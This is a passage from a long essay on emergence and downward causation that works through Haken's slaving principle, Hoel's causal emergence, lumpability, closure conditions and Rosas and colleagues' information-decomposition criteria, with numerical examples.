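The main objection to reading the principle as top-down causation is that q is itself made of the parts' motion. In a fluid heated from below, q is the strength of the rolling motion, and the rolling motion is how the fluid moves. So claiming that q fixes s means claiming that one feature of the fluid's motion fixes another. In a laser, the light and the atoms are different things, so the light can act on an atom, but this is ordinary causation between components, as when a magnet moves a nail.

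Schmietendorf reports a distinction by the philosopher Achim Stephan that fits this objection. On a descriptive reading, the slaving principle means that a few variables are enough to represent the system's large-scale behaviour. On a causal reading, whatever those variables represent determines what the parts do. The mathematics supports the descriptive reading, but the causal reading needs a further argument. Bishop offers one for heated fluids, arguing that the laws governing the parts do not fully determine what the parts will do and that the rolling cells help determine it. Schmietendorf points out that Haken's theory instead assumes that the equations for the parts are complete, so it leaves nothing for the whole to determine.

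### Monkeys that estimate their own power

The atoms in a laser respond to the light that reaches them without keeping a record of what the other atoms are doing. Some animals come closer to keeping such a record. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute argues that downward causation begins when the parts of a system estimate a collective property and adjust their behaviour to the estimate. In her account, the animals themselves do this coarse-graining, rather than a scientist observing them.

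Flack's example is a group of macaques. Two monkeys fight repeatedly until one decides that it usually loses and begins to signal subordination to the other at peaceful moments. The signal condenses a long history of fights into a single fact about the pair, and a monkey that has sent one can probably forget the details. Afterwards the two fight less and spend more time near each other. Each monkey also seems to keep a rough record of how many signals it has received and from whom. This lets it estimate its power, which Flack defines as how much the group agrees that it can win fights. When power is very unevenly distributed, the few monkeys at the top can break up others' fights without being challenged.

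Fights occur many times an hour, but the distribution of power changes much more slowly, so monkeys can use it to predict what they stand to lose in an encounter. Flack calls it apparent downward causation if at least some animals adjust to such estimates, even poor ones. For effective downward causation, the collective property must also predict the system's future and survive small disturbances, nearly all the animals must use it, and their estimates must largely agree. As the estimates converge, the mutual information between the property and the animals' behaviour should rise.

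A field biologist could check these conditions, which is an advantage over the slaving principle. Flack avoids conflict with physics because only the monkeys act in her account, and she leaves open whether it meets strict definitions of causation. A monkey that overestimates its power will act on the mistake, so the immediate cause of its behaviour is the estimate in its brain. The real distribution of power affects its behaviour through the signals it has seen and remembered. Kim could accept every step in this chain, since each is an ordinary effect of one animal on another.

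The harder problem for Flack is to say what makes an estimate good enough. Power is only loosely tied to fighting ability, as a share price is to a company's value, and both power and price depend partly on what everyone believes. A group can organise itself around a poor summary for a long time if the summary changes slowly. Flack proposes measuring how much of the collective property comes from the surroundings and how much the group has constructed. She also assumes that the monkeys want to avoid harmful fights, so her account explains how the state of the group guides an animal that already has this goal.

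### A thousand coupled populations

Walker, Cisneros and Davies (2012), in *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation*, made a larger claim. They proposed that major steps in evolution, including the origin of life and of many-celled organisms, involve a reversal in the main direction of information flow, from bottom-up to top-down. They illustrated the proposal with a simulation of 1,000 populations. Without coupling, population i grows from one generation to the next by the logistic rule

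f(x) = r x(1 − x/100),

where x is its present size and r its rate of reproduction. Growth is fast when the population is small and collapses as it nears 100. They drew each r at random between 3.9 and 4.0, a range in which the size of a population fluctuates chaotically. They then mixed in the average:

next x = (1 − ε) f(x) + εm,

where m is the average of f(x) over all 1,000 populations, and ε is the strength of the coupling. For example, a population of 50 with r = 4 would grow to 100 by itself. If ε is 0.2 and m is 60, it grows to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 instead.

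They started every population at 1 and ran the model for 10,000 generations. To find the direction of information flow, they used transfer entropy, which measures how much the recent past of one series helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past reveals:

T(Y→X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) log [p(x′|x, y) / p(x′|x)].

Here x′ is the next value of X, and x and y are the recent values of X and Y. If Y is a series of fair coin tosses and X copies each toss one step later, T(Y→X) is 1 bit and T(X→Y) is zero. Walker and colleagues compared the flow from the average population size to one randomly chosen population with the flow in the other direction.

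| Coupling ε | Behaviour of the average | Information flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | rough three-step cycle | nearly equal both ways |
| 0.1 | disordered | no collective pattern to explain |
| 0.2 | rough four-step cycle | slightly more top-down |
| 0.25 | two-step cycle | mostly top-down |
| 0.3 | full synchrony | zero both ways |
| 0.4 | chaotic, populations not in step | mostly top-down |
| 0.7 | full synchrony | zero both ways |

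Top-down flow was thus larger in most of the collective states, including several where the average had less weight in the rule than the population's own growth. Walker and colleagues attribute the exception at 0.075 to clustering, which an average over all the populations does not capture.

A more serious difficulty is that the measure falls to zero when all the populations move together, because the history of one population then already contains everything the average could add. Walker and colleagues' evidence for top-down causation therefore disappears at full synchrony, which they regard as the point where a truly collective entity arrives.

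The model also has a top-down influence built in, because m appears in the rule for every population. They reply that other studies found similar behaviour in models where each element was coupled only to its neighbours. In their own model, m is an average, and one could replace it with the 1,000 terms that make it up, as in Lemma 1. It is also not very surprising that an average of 1,000 populations gives more information about one of them than that one gives about the average. Transfer entropy measures prediction, and the simulation did not test the effect of intervening on the average. In a footnote, they remain agnostic about whether a full molecular account could replace talk of information as a cause.

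It is even harder to draw conclusions about evolution from this model. The populations do not inherit anything, compete or undergo selection, and the experimenters chose the value of ε. The simulation shows that coupling can produce collective behaviour, but it does not explain why living things would have become more strongly coupled.

### Programs and electrons

A computer avoids some of these difficulties because engineers know how every level of it works. The cosmologist George Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel use it as their main example. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (Ellis and Drossel, 2019) traces a program's influence down to the computer's electrons. Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing neighbouring items and swapping any pair in the wrong order. Other software translates the program into machine code, which the hardware turns into a timed series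 of voltages on transistors. In the common type of transistor they describe, current flows only when the voltage on a part called the gate exceeds a threshold.

In physics, the Hamiltonian is the expression for a system's total energy, from which its motion follows. Ellis and Drossel write the effect of the gate as an extra term in the Hamiltonian of the electrons:

H_V(t) = Σ eV(r_i, t),

where e is the charge of an electron and V(r_i, t) is the electric potential at the position of electron i at time t. As the program runs, this term changes, and with it the paths open to the electrons. The voltage acts like a wire that someone keeps bending while the bead slides along it. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) lists such changing constraints as one of three mechanisms of downward causation, along with creating, altering or deleting the parts and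 coupling them to their environment.

Ellis and Drossel test for causation by asking whether changing the program changes how electrons flow in the same hardware. Because it does, they conclude that algorithms, though abstract, have causal powers, and that physics alone is not causally complete. They also argue that a computer's earlier physical state often fails to determine its later state. An aircraft's landing system, for instance, keeps receiving new readings of wind and height that were not in the computer when it started.

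An anonymous referee objected that every such input, like the storage of every program, is itself a physical process. Ellis and Drossel accept this, but reply that the logic of the program determines which physical processes take place. However, changing a program in a computer requires changing the physical state of its memory, which is Baumgartner's difficulty again. Ellis and Drossel also grant that once a program and all its data are in memory, the rest of the computation is fixed. The unpredictability in the landing system comes from considering the computer without the weather. Similarly, V(t) looks like an outside influence on the electrons only if one leaves out the charges elsewhere in the circuit that produce it.

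Ellis and Drossel have a separate argument that doesn't depend on where one draws the line. Physicists who explain a transistor don't derive its behaviour from the basic Hamiltonian for its electrons and ions. They add approximations, classical elements and statistical assumptions at each stage. Ellis and Drossel hold that this gap between the Hamiltonian and the transistor's behaviour exists in nature, not only in our calculations. If they are right, microphysics is incomplete, contrary to the usual picture. But that would not by itself show that the program fills the gap. Chance might fill it, or the heat and random collisions that they also invoke.

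Ellis and Drossel's direct answer to the exclusion argument is that it ignores how a physical state came to realise a sorting program. No law of physics makes such a program appear, and a random arrangement of symbols would almost never produce one. This is true, and it raises a historical question of the kind Campbell asked. Computers run sorting programs because people wanted sorted lists, and Ellis and Drossel themselves trace computer programs to the needs and values of individuals and societies. This explains where the program's purpose came from only by starting with people who already had purposes.

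### Why a laser has no goal

A laser satisfies the slaving equations as well as any system does, but it has no goal, even though it recovers from some disturbances, as the whirlpool above a drain does. If something briefly blocks half of the wave's amplitude, q drops to 0.5 and then climbs back towards 1.

The laser does not favor q = 1 over q = −1, just as the parity-keeping rule does not favor even over odd. The two values describe waves of equal brightness with their peaks and troughs exchanged. If the pump weakens so that λ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, q drops from 1 to about 0.71 and stays there while the pump is weak. Unlike a thermostat, the laser does not restore the earlier value.

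An engineer can change this by adding a light sensor and a circuit that strengthens the pump whenever the beam is dimmer than a chosen level. The laser then holds its brightness when the pump weakens, within the limits of the power supply. This is feedback control, which Ellis counts as a separate form of top-down causation. The light and the atoms interact as they did before, and the new behaviour comes from the circuit that compares the beam with the chosen level.

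## Comparing causal strength and self-sufficiency across levels

Eliminating the fast variable from the laser model leaves an equation, dq/dt = 0.1q − 0.1q³, in which the large-scale pattern is the only variable. A macro description like this can have two distinct properties. Its causal relations can be more reliable than those of the micro description, and it can follow its own laws, so that knowing the micro state does not help to predict it. A system can have either property without the other. Neither is the same as an effect of the whole on its parts, though people often conflate the two properties and take results like this as evidence of downward causation.

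### Effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, argued that a macro description can be causally stronger than the micro description it summarises. They measured strength by effective information: the mutual information between a system's present and next state when an experimenter sets the present state uniformly at random. For a system with n states,

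EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖p̄), where D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

Here pᵢ is the distribution of the next state after the experimenter sets state i, and p̄ is the average of these distributions over all n states. D measures how far pᵢ departs from p̄, so EI is the average difference that setting a particular state makes to what happens next.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states. Each of the first three states leads to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads to itself. The average distribution p̄ gives each state a probability of 1/4. D is log₂((1/3)/(1/4)), or 0.415 bits, for each of the first three states and log₂(1/(1/4)), or 2 bits, for the fourth. The effective information is therefore (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

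We can now group the first three states as A and call the fourth B. Each is always followed by itself, so setting A or B at random gives 1 bit, as with two coins glued together. Hoel calls the gain of 0.19 bits causal emergence.

Effective information is the product of a system's size, log₂ n, and its effectiveness, which is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor and 0 if every successor is equally likely. Degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successor. In the four-state example, the size is 2 bits, determinism is 0.41 and degeneracy is 0. Grouping the states halves the size to 1 bit but raises the effectiveness to 1.

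Grouping states can raise effective information even without noise. If the first three states all lead to state 1 with certainty, determinism is 1 but degeneracy is 0.59, and the effective information is again 0.81 bits. Grouping those three states raises it to 1 bit, as before. In Hoel's larger example, a network of six deterministic logic gates, grouping raises the effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

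Hoel compares a macro description to an error-correcting code. Sending two bits per step through the four-state system, with one message for each state, produces many errors because the first three states are soon confused. Using only the difference between A and B sends one bit per step without errors, so a twelve-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel identifies emergence with this error correction.

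### Where the extra information comes from

The gain depends on how often the experimenter tries each state. In the micro calculation, the fourth state gets a quarter of the trials. In the macro calculation, A and B get half each, so the fourth state gets half and each of the others a sixth. If the experimenter uses these macro proportions at the micro level, the four-state description also gives exactly 1 bit. If the experimenter instead tries all four states equally often and records only A or B, the grouped description gives 0.81 bits, the same as the four-state description. Grouping can never increase mutual information under a fixed distribution of micro states, because it only discards distinctions.

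The effect is much stronger in larger systems. If 99 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, the micro description has only 0.08 bits of effective information, while the two-state description still has 1 bit. The micro figure is low because the experimenter tries the exceptional state only once in a hundred trials.

Hoel accepts that a macro description "warps" the distribution of interventions, and builds his theory on this. Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the most information it can carry under the best choice of inputs. Hoel argues that systems have a similar causal capacity, and that sometimes only a macro description uses all of it. But the micro transition probabilities determine the channel's capacity, and no grouping of micro states can exceed it.

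Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that nothing in a natural system corresponds to the uniform distribution. Hoel defends its use by arguing that causal analysis should resemble a randomised trial, in which the experimenter decides who takes the drug instead of leaving it to the patients' habits. This is a good reason to intervene instead of only observing, but it does not justify equal proportions at each level, since a trial is still randomised if nine patients in ten receive the drug.

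Hoel also replies that nature may set a system's states with some regular distribution, which may happen to match a macro description. Eberhardt and Lee answer that the theory then identifies only potential causal emergence. Knowing a telephone line's capacity does not establish that anyone is using the best code, and one would similarly have to find out separately what inputs a real system receives. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst examines whether the averages in the theory describe the system itself or an investigator's uncertainty about its exact state. The four-state example favours the second reading, or at least the view that the gain belongs to a way of probing the system.

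### Grouping states that have different effects

Maximising effective information can also group states that do different things. Suppose an animal's condition changes from one week to the next with these probabilities:

| This week | Healthy next week | Ill next week | Dead next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ill | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three-state description has 0.73 bits of effective information. Grouping "healthy" and "ill" as "alive" raises it to 0.76 bits, the highest value of any grouping. The grouped description assigns every living animal a 10 per cent risk of dying within a week, although the risk is zero for a healthy animal and 20 per cent for an ill one.

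This is the problem with total cholesterol, which has no single effect on the heart. Hoel avoids it formally by defining an intervention on a macro state as an even mixture of interventions on the micro states it groups together. Eberhardt and Lee regard this choice as ad hoc and construct three-state systems in which the grouped states differ even more than the healthy and ill animals do. They want a macro cause to be proportional in Yablo's sense, meaning that, given the macro cause, its finer details make no further difference to the effect.

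Their other main objection is that Hoel's account generally gives different answers depending on whether one groups states before or after working out what happens over two time steps. An account of several levels should give the same answer either way. In one of their examples, maximising effective information merges two states if the time step is short and none if it is twice as long. The animal example has a milder form of the problem. The alive-or-dead description predicts that 81 per cent of living animals survive two weeks. If half of them start healthy and half ill, the true figure is 82 per cent, and after three weeks the prediction is 73 per cent and the true figure 75 per cent.

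Eberhardt and Lee suggest grouping causes separately from effects. Under the parity-copying rule, the present parity determines the first switch's next value but carries no information about the next parity, because coin tosses set the other two switches. Hoel's method groups the states the same way at both times, so it assigns the parity zero bits of effective information and misses its effect on the first switch.

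### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory for two main reasons. Critics had objected to its dependence on effective information and a uniform distribution, and it selected only one best scale, whereas a computer or a brain seems to work at several. The new version builds on sufficiency, which is how likely the effect is given the cause, and necessity, which is how unlikely the effect is without it. For whole systems, Hoel generalises these to determinism and specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, and scores each scale by

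CP = determinism + specificity − 1.

CP stands for "causal primitives" and equals the old effectiveness. In the theory, states are grouped along a path of successively coarser groupings, and each grouping contributes the amount by which it raises CP. For the four-state example, CP is 0.41 at the micro level, 0.58 after grouping two of the three interchangeable states, and 1 after grouping all three, so the two steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel uses the entropy of these gains to measure how evenly they are spread over the path, and calls it emergent complexity. In this example it is 0.87 bits, and the maximum for two steps is 1 bit.

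In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the 2025 theory from one path at a time to every possible grouping. There are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight. A grouping's contribution is the amount by which its CP exceeds that of every finer grouping below it. In a five-state system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states, only five of the 52 groupings contribute, and the grouping into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most. They also design systems in which only one macro grouping contributes. For instance, if a system moves around a ring of states with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise stays where it is, merging the whole ring increases CP, but merging part of it does not.

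The new measure detects emergence in cases that the old one missed. Under the parity-keeping rule, the effective information is 0.53 bits for both the eight micro states and the two parities, so there is no emergence under the old theory. CP, however, rises from 0.18 for the micro states to 0.53 for the parities. Hoel presents a similar eight-state system as evidence that the old theory underestimated emergence.

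The score rises because CP, which is determinism plus specificity minus 1, equals the mutual information between present and next state divided by log₂ n. The parity-keeping rule has 0.53 bits of mutual information at both levels, but this is divided by 3 at the micro level and by 1 at the macro level. CP therefore measures the proportion of a level's distinctions that survive from one step to the next, and a level can score higher by having fewer distinctions to preserve. In 2016, Hoel argued that a good measure should rate a dimmer with 256 settings above an on-off switch because it gives 8 bits of control instead of 1, but CP gives both a score of 1.

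Division by size also explains Hoel's answer to critics of the uniform distribution. He still recommends using it at each level, because we compare a light switch's "up" and "down" positions without first counting its atoms. But he points out that gains in CP can also appear under other distributions, including observed ones. In the four-state example, keeping all the micro states equally likely makes A three times as likely as B, and CP still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. The mutual information is the same at both levels, so the whole rise comes from dividing by 1 instead of 2.

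Another defence is that causal emergence does not depend on which measure of causation one uses. Comolatti and Hoel concluded this after comparing measures, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*. The measures' agreement is less surprising if, as Hoel says, they all combine sufficiency and necessity. It shows that the gains do not depend on one particular formula, but it does not answer the objection about proportions.

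The 2025 theory partly answers Eberhardt and Lee's other objections. Hoel discards any grouping that does not reproduce the micro dynamics over time, which should exclude the alive-or-dead description. Jansma and Hoel drop this requirement. They say that checking for it did not change their results significantly, but they do not show the data. Without the check, the alive-or-dead grouping counts as emergent again because it raises CP from 0.46 to 0.76.

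In all versions of the theory, causal emergence requires some uncertainty about causes or effects at the micro level. If every micro state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor, CP is already 1 and no grouping can improve on it. Classical mechanics has this property for a complete, isolated system. Hoel replies that it is an open question whether fundamental physics is like this, and that only a model of the entire universe could be free of uncertainty. Such a model would leave nobody outside to intervene, so he thinks causation would disappear from it along with emergence. On this view, the theory can still be used in biology, where investigators always leave something out. But some causal emergence then results from what the model omits, such as the water molecules that jostle a protein.

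Hoel thinks that the theory also answers the exclusion argument, because every scale now keeps its own share of the causation, whereas in the original version the macro level could displace the micro level as the better cause. But Kim compared the macro variable with the complete micro state in the same situation, where the macro variable gives no more information about the next state than the micro state does. Jansma and Hoel go further and suggest that human freedom requires the psychological scale to contribute to the workings of the brain. However, a high CP for psychological states would show only that they follow one another reliably, not that a wish does anything that the nerve cells realising it do not.

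Hoel distinguishes his theory from top-down causation, a label he thinks has been applied to too many different things. His calculations compare macro-to-macro relations with micro-to-micro relations, but do not measure the effect of a macro state on a part.

### Lumpability

A macro description follows laws of its own if one can predict it without asking which micro state realises it. For a system whose next state depends only on its present state, the exact condition is called strong lumpability. For any two states i and k in the same group, and for every group G,

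Σ p(i→j) = Σ p(k→j), with both sums over the states j in G.

In words, all members of a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group. Consider three states with these transition probabilities:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

States 2 and 3 behave differently, since the system tends to stay in whichever one it is in. But from either one, it moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and remains within the pair with probability 0.8, so the two can be merged into a single state M. The merged system moves from 1 to M with probability 0.5 and from M to 1 with probability 0.2.

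Changing the last row to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) breaks this. The probability of leaving M is now 0.2 from state 2 and 0.4 from state 3. The merged system also acquires a memory, because the best prediction of its next step now depends on how long it has been in M. Just after it arrives from state 1, states 2 and 3 are equally likely, so the probability of returning to state 1 at the next step is 0.3. If it stays in M for one more step, it is more likely to be in state 2, and the probability falls to about 0.286.

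Weak lumpability is a weaker condition under which the merged system has no memory only for certain starting distributions. A process that satisfies only this condition can lose its simple macro law if something disturbs it.

Merging states 2 and 3 in the original system reduces the effective information from 0.31 to 0.07 bits and CP from 0.20 to 0.07. The merged level is self-sufficient but causally weaker, because merging discards each state's tendency to persist. The alive-or-dead description, by contrast, scores higher than the three-state description but is not lumpable, because only ill animals die.

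Hoel says that checking for lumpability shows only that a macro description is a valid compression, not that it adds anything. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, likewise treat consistency and improvement as separate conditions. They point out that grouping all the states together is consistent, although the resulting description gives no information about the system. Which property matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to ignore micro details needs lumpability, however high the macro description scores.

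### Informational, causal and computational closure

McKenzie holds that a level of nature is well defined if it has closure. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define three kinds of closure in *Software in the natural world*, using computer software as their model. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the exact state of the electrons in the transistors that store them.

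Informational closure concerns prediction. A macro variable V has it if the past of the micro state gives no more information about V's future than V's own past does:

I(past of V; future of V) = I(past of x; future of V).

This must hold however far ahead one forecasts. The merged state meets this condition in the lumpable example but not in the altered version, because there, knowing whether the system is in state 2 or state 3 improves the forecast.

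Causal closure compares two ways of grouping histories. Histories of V, or histories of the micro state, are grouped together if they lead to the same forecast for V. The groups are called causal states. V is causally closed if the two sets of causal states match, so that V's own history shows every difference relevant to its future. In the lumpable system, both methods give two causal states, one for state 1 and one for M. In the altered system, the micro histories give three causal states, while the histories of V give a long series that depends on the time already spent in M.

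Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. As with mutual information, causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if investigators observe the whole system. If they do, they can control V at its own level. For example, someone can raise the temperature of a glass of water but can hardly change the momentum of one chosen molecule.

A macro variable has computational closure if its causal states are a grouping of the micro system's causal states, so that simplifying the micro model gives the macro model. For a macro variable computed from the present micro state, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse. For example, under the parity-copying rule, the first switch seen alone behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, so it has just one causal state, which is trivially a grouping of the micro ones. The switch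 is therefore computationally closed, but it lacks informational closure because someone who sees all three switches can predict its next value with certainty.

A level can also be informationally closed for trivial reasons. Rosas and colleagues note that a component that is pure noise is closed because nothing at any level helps to predict it. Parity under the copying rule is closed for the same reason. Two exact copies of a process would also count as two closed levels, although they perform the same computation. To avoid overcounting, Rosas and colleagues compare the models of the levels rather than the groupings themselves. Pure noise then has the same one-state model as a variable that never changes, and the two copies share a single model.

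Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's dynamical independence is the same requirement as informational closure, stated in terms of transfer entropy, the measure that Walker and colleagues applied to their coupled populations. A macro variable is dynamically independent if the transfer entropy from the micro system to it is zero, meaning that the micro past does not improve a forecast based on the variable's own past. Independence can be a matter of degree, so investigators can search for the macro variables that come closest to it.

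An earlier version of the idea appears in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), which proposes searching for functions of the micro variables that depend least on further micro information. It notes that several macro variables can be highly independent as a group even if each is less independent alone. For instance, the numbers of foxes and rabbits on an island may be enough to predict both populations, while the number of foxes alone is not enough to predict the fox population.

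Hoel objects to using mutual information for causal questions because it depends on how often a system visits each of its states. For example, a ring of switches that copy one another has the same wiring however much its starting states vary, but the mutual information changes with that variation. This is a fair objection to drawing causal conclusions from recordings, but it doesn't apply to strong lumpability, which depends only on the transition probabilities.

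### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction applies the idea of self-sufficiency to models with several interacting variables, and it is defined by interventions from the start. Suppose there is a detailed model L, a simpler model H, a rule f that translates states of L into states of H, and a rule g that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

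f(result of i in L) = result of g(i) in H.

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into the simple model must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the simple model.

Let L be the copying rule written out for three switches, and let H have two variables, the present parity and the next value of the first switch. In H, even parity turns the first switch on and odd parity turns it off. Setting the switches to 010 in L turns the first switch off. This setting translates to "make the parity odd" in H, which also turns the first switch off. The models agree for all eight settings, so H is an abstraction of L. If 000 turned the first switch off instead, 000 and 011 would have different results in L even though both translate to "make the parity even", and no version of H could match both.

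Causal abstraction thus lets researchers group causes and effects separately, as Eberhardt and Lee recommend. It correctly identifies the effect of parity on the first switch, which effective information misses. However, the result depends on which interventions are permitted, and agreement is easier to achieve when there are few. Liu and Zhang's warning about trivial groupings also applies, because a model with a single unchanging state is an abstraction of anything. Researchers also use the definition to test claims about what neural networks compute.

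An abstraction also does not settle the exclusion argument. It shows that the simple model's causes pass Woodward's test, but the detailed model still gives all the same results.

### Self-sufficiency without effects on the parts

All the closure conditions limit how micro details can affect the macro variable V. If V is closed, differences between micro states with the same V do not affect V's future. Downward causation runs the other way, from V to the parts, and closure does not require V to affect any particular part.

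In the three-switch example, using nontrivial closure as a test for influence on individual parts gives the wrong answer under both rules. Under the parity-keeping rule, parity is closed and its law is not trivial, since it stays the same nine times in ten. Yet the present parity has no effect on any single switch. Each switch is on in half of the even states and half of the odd ones, so its next value is a fair coin toss either way. The parity restricts the combination of all three switches, which measures of synergy are designed to detect. Under the copying rule, the parity completely controls the first switch, but the sequence of parities is random.

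Effective information is no better as a sign of goal pursuit, and it can even be low when a system reliably reaches its goal. Hoel notes that high degeneracy is characteristic of attractors, because many states lead to the same attractor. A controller that always reached its set point in one step would have zero effective information, since its starting state would not affect the outcome.

Under the rule that restores even parity by flipping the first switch, for example, the next parity is even whatever the present parity is, so the effective information at the level of parity is zero. Under the parity-keeping rule, which has no goal, it is 0.53 bits. Causal Emergence 2.0 gives its highest score, a CP of 1, to a grouping by the values of the second and third switches, which the rule never changes. Parity, the only thing the system regulates, gets the lowest possible score. Exchanging "odd"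 and "even" in the rule gives the system the opposite goal but changes none of these numbers.

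## Measuring downward causation as information held only by the whole

The parity-copying rule and the parity-keeping rule both produce synergy, but the synergistic information is about the next value of a single switch under the parity-copying rule and only about the next parity under the parity-keeping rule. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which variables carry the information and what it is about. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, deals with which variables carry the information.

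### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mediano and colleagues explain the decomposition with a person's two eyes. Information about colour is redundant, because either eye alone provides it. Information about depth that comes from comparing the two views is synergistic. Information is unique if only one source provides it, as when an object at the far left is visible only to the left eye. For two sources A and B and a target Y,

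I(A,B;Y) = Red + Un(A) + Un(B) + Syn

I(A;Y) = Red + Un(A)

I(B;Y) = Red + Un(B)

Mutual information gives three equations for four unknowns, so it does not determine the pieces. Researchers have to add a rule for one piece, usually the redundancy, and they have proposed several such rules.

The choice of redundancy measure can change the synergy a good deal. Suppose a safe opens only if two people both turn their keys, and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn theirs. The safe opens a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about it is −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.811 bits. Someone who learns the first person's decision has no uncertainty left if that person did not turn the key, and 1 bit if she did, which is 0.5 bits on average. Each decision alone therefore carries 0.311 bits, and the two together carry 0.811 bits. By the equations, synergy minus redundancy is 0.811 − 2 × 0.311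 = 0.189 bits. If independent decisions cannot be redundant, the synergy is 0.189 bits. A common alternative, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which makes the redundancy 0.311 bits and the synergy 0.5 bits.

Parity avoids this dispute. An XOR gate computes the parity of two inputs, giving 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If fair coin tosses set the inputs, neither input alone carries any information about the output. Provided that no piece can be negative, the redundant and unique pieces must then be zero, and the one bit that the inputs together carry about the output is all synergy.

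The number of pieces grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four. Rosas and colleagues keep the theory manageable by grouping the pieces, and their main results hold for any redundancy rule with a few basic properties.

### Downward causation and causal decoupling

In their definition, a feature V of the whole exerts downward causation on part j if

Un(V(t); xⱼ(t′) | x(t)) > 0, where t′ is later than t.

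V therefore carries information about the part's future that no single part carries at time t. Under the copying rule, the parity carries 1 bit of this information about the first switch.

A feature shows causal decoupling if it shares information with its own future that no single part has at either time. Under the parity-keeping rule, the parity carries 0.53 bits of such information about its own future. The decoupling is pure, because the parity has no effect on any single switch. Rosas and colleagues compare such a feature to a "statistical ghost" that perpetuates itself without any individual part influencing it or responding to it.

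A system can have both. Suppose the present parity sets the first switch, as in the copying rule, and the next parity matches the present one with probability 0.9. From 011, which is even, the first switch becomes 1, so the system goes to 101 or 110 with probability 0.45 each and to 100 or 111 with probability 0.05 each.

Researchers can test for emergence without first choosing a feature. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature of either kind exactly when the present states of its parts carry synergistic information about its next state. They call the amount of this information the system's emergence capacity and divide it into a downward component and a decoupled one.

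They also describe an emergent feature as having causal influence that is "not mediated by any of the parts of the system". This is misleading, because under the copying rule the three switches mediate all of the parity's influence. By their own definition of supervenience, V tells someone who already knows the micro state nothing more about the future:

I(V(t); x(t′) | x(t)) = 0.

"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible to single parts. The theory also has stricter versions, in which emergence of order k requires that no group of k or fewer parts carries the information. The parity of three switches meets this requirement at orders 1 and 2. No feature of a three-part system can meet it at order 3, because the group of three is the complete micro state. Kim's exclusion argument compares the higher level with that complete state, so the definition does not answer the argument.

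### Three practical criteria

Calculating all the pieces for a large system requires more data than investigators usually have. Rosas and colleagues therefore provide three quantities that use only pairs of variables:

Ψ = I(V(t); V(t′)) − Σⱼ I(xⱼ(t); V(t′))

Δ = maxⱼ [I(V(t); xⱼ(t′)) − Σᵢ I(xᵢ(t); xⱼ(t′))]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V(t); xⱼ(t′))

Ψ is the information V provides about its own future minus the sum of the information each part separately provides about V's future. Δ is the same difference calculated for the future of a single part, using the part that gives the largest value. Γ is the most information V provides about the future of any single part. A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence, a positive Δ to establish downward causation, and a positive Ψ with Γ equal to zero to establish causal decoupling.

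With V as the parity, and all eight micro states equally likely at the start, the values in bits are:

| Rule for the three switches | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity-keeping | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity-copying | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| No switch ever changes | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of Ψ. If the switches never change, their parity never changes either, and the state of any single switch gives no information about it. Three switches that do not interact therefore meet the criteria for perfect causal decoupling. This follows from the theory, not just from the shortcut. For one way of measuring synergy, Rosas and colleagues prove that in a system with unchanging statistics, every feature that is independent of each single part and helps to predict its own future counts as emergent. Ψ can thus be positive just because each part persists separately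 and the feature combines them. Δ avoids this false positive because each switch predicts its own future.

### Particles, flocks and a monkey's wrist

Rosas and colleagues tried the criteria on two simulations and one set of brain recordings. The first simulation was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, known as particles, sustain themselves. In each trial, the researchers placed two particles of varying types and positions facing each other on a 15-by-15 grid and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of particle were present, but not their positions.

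The initial value of V carried 0.99 bits about the final value, and Ψ was 0.58 ± 0.02 bits, so the separate contributions of the 225 cells added up to only about 0.41 bits. Γ was 0.009 bits, close to zero but not strictly meeting the condition for decoupling. The positive Ψ is not very surprising, since a particle covers several cells and its position varied, so no single cell could identify it. Comparing V with small blocks of cells would be a harder test.

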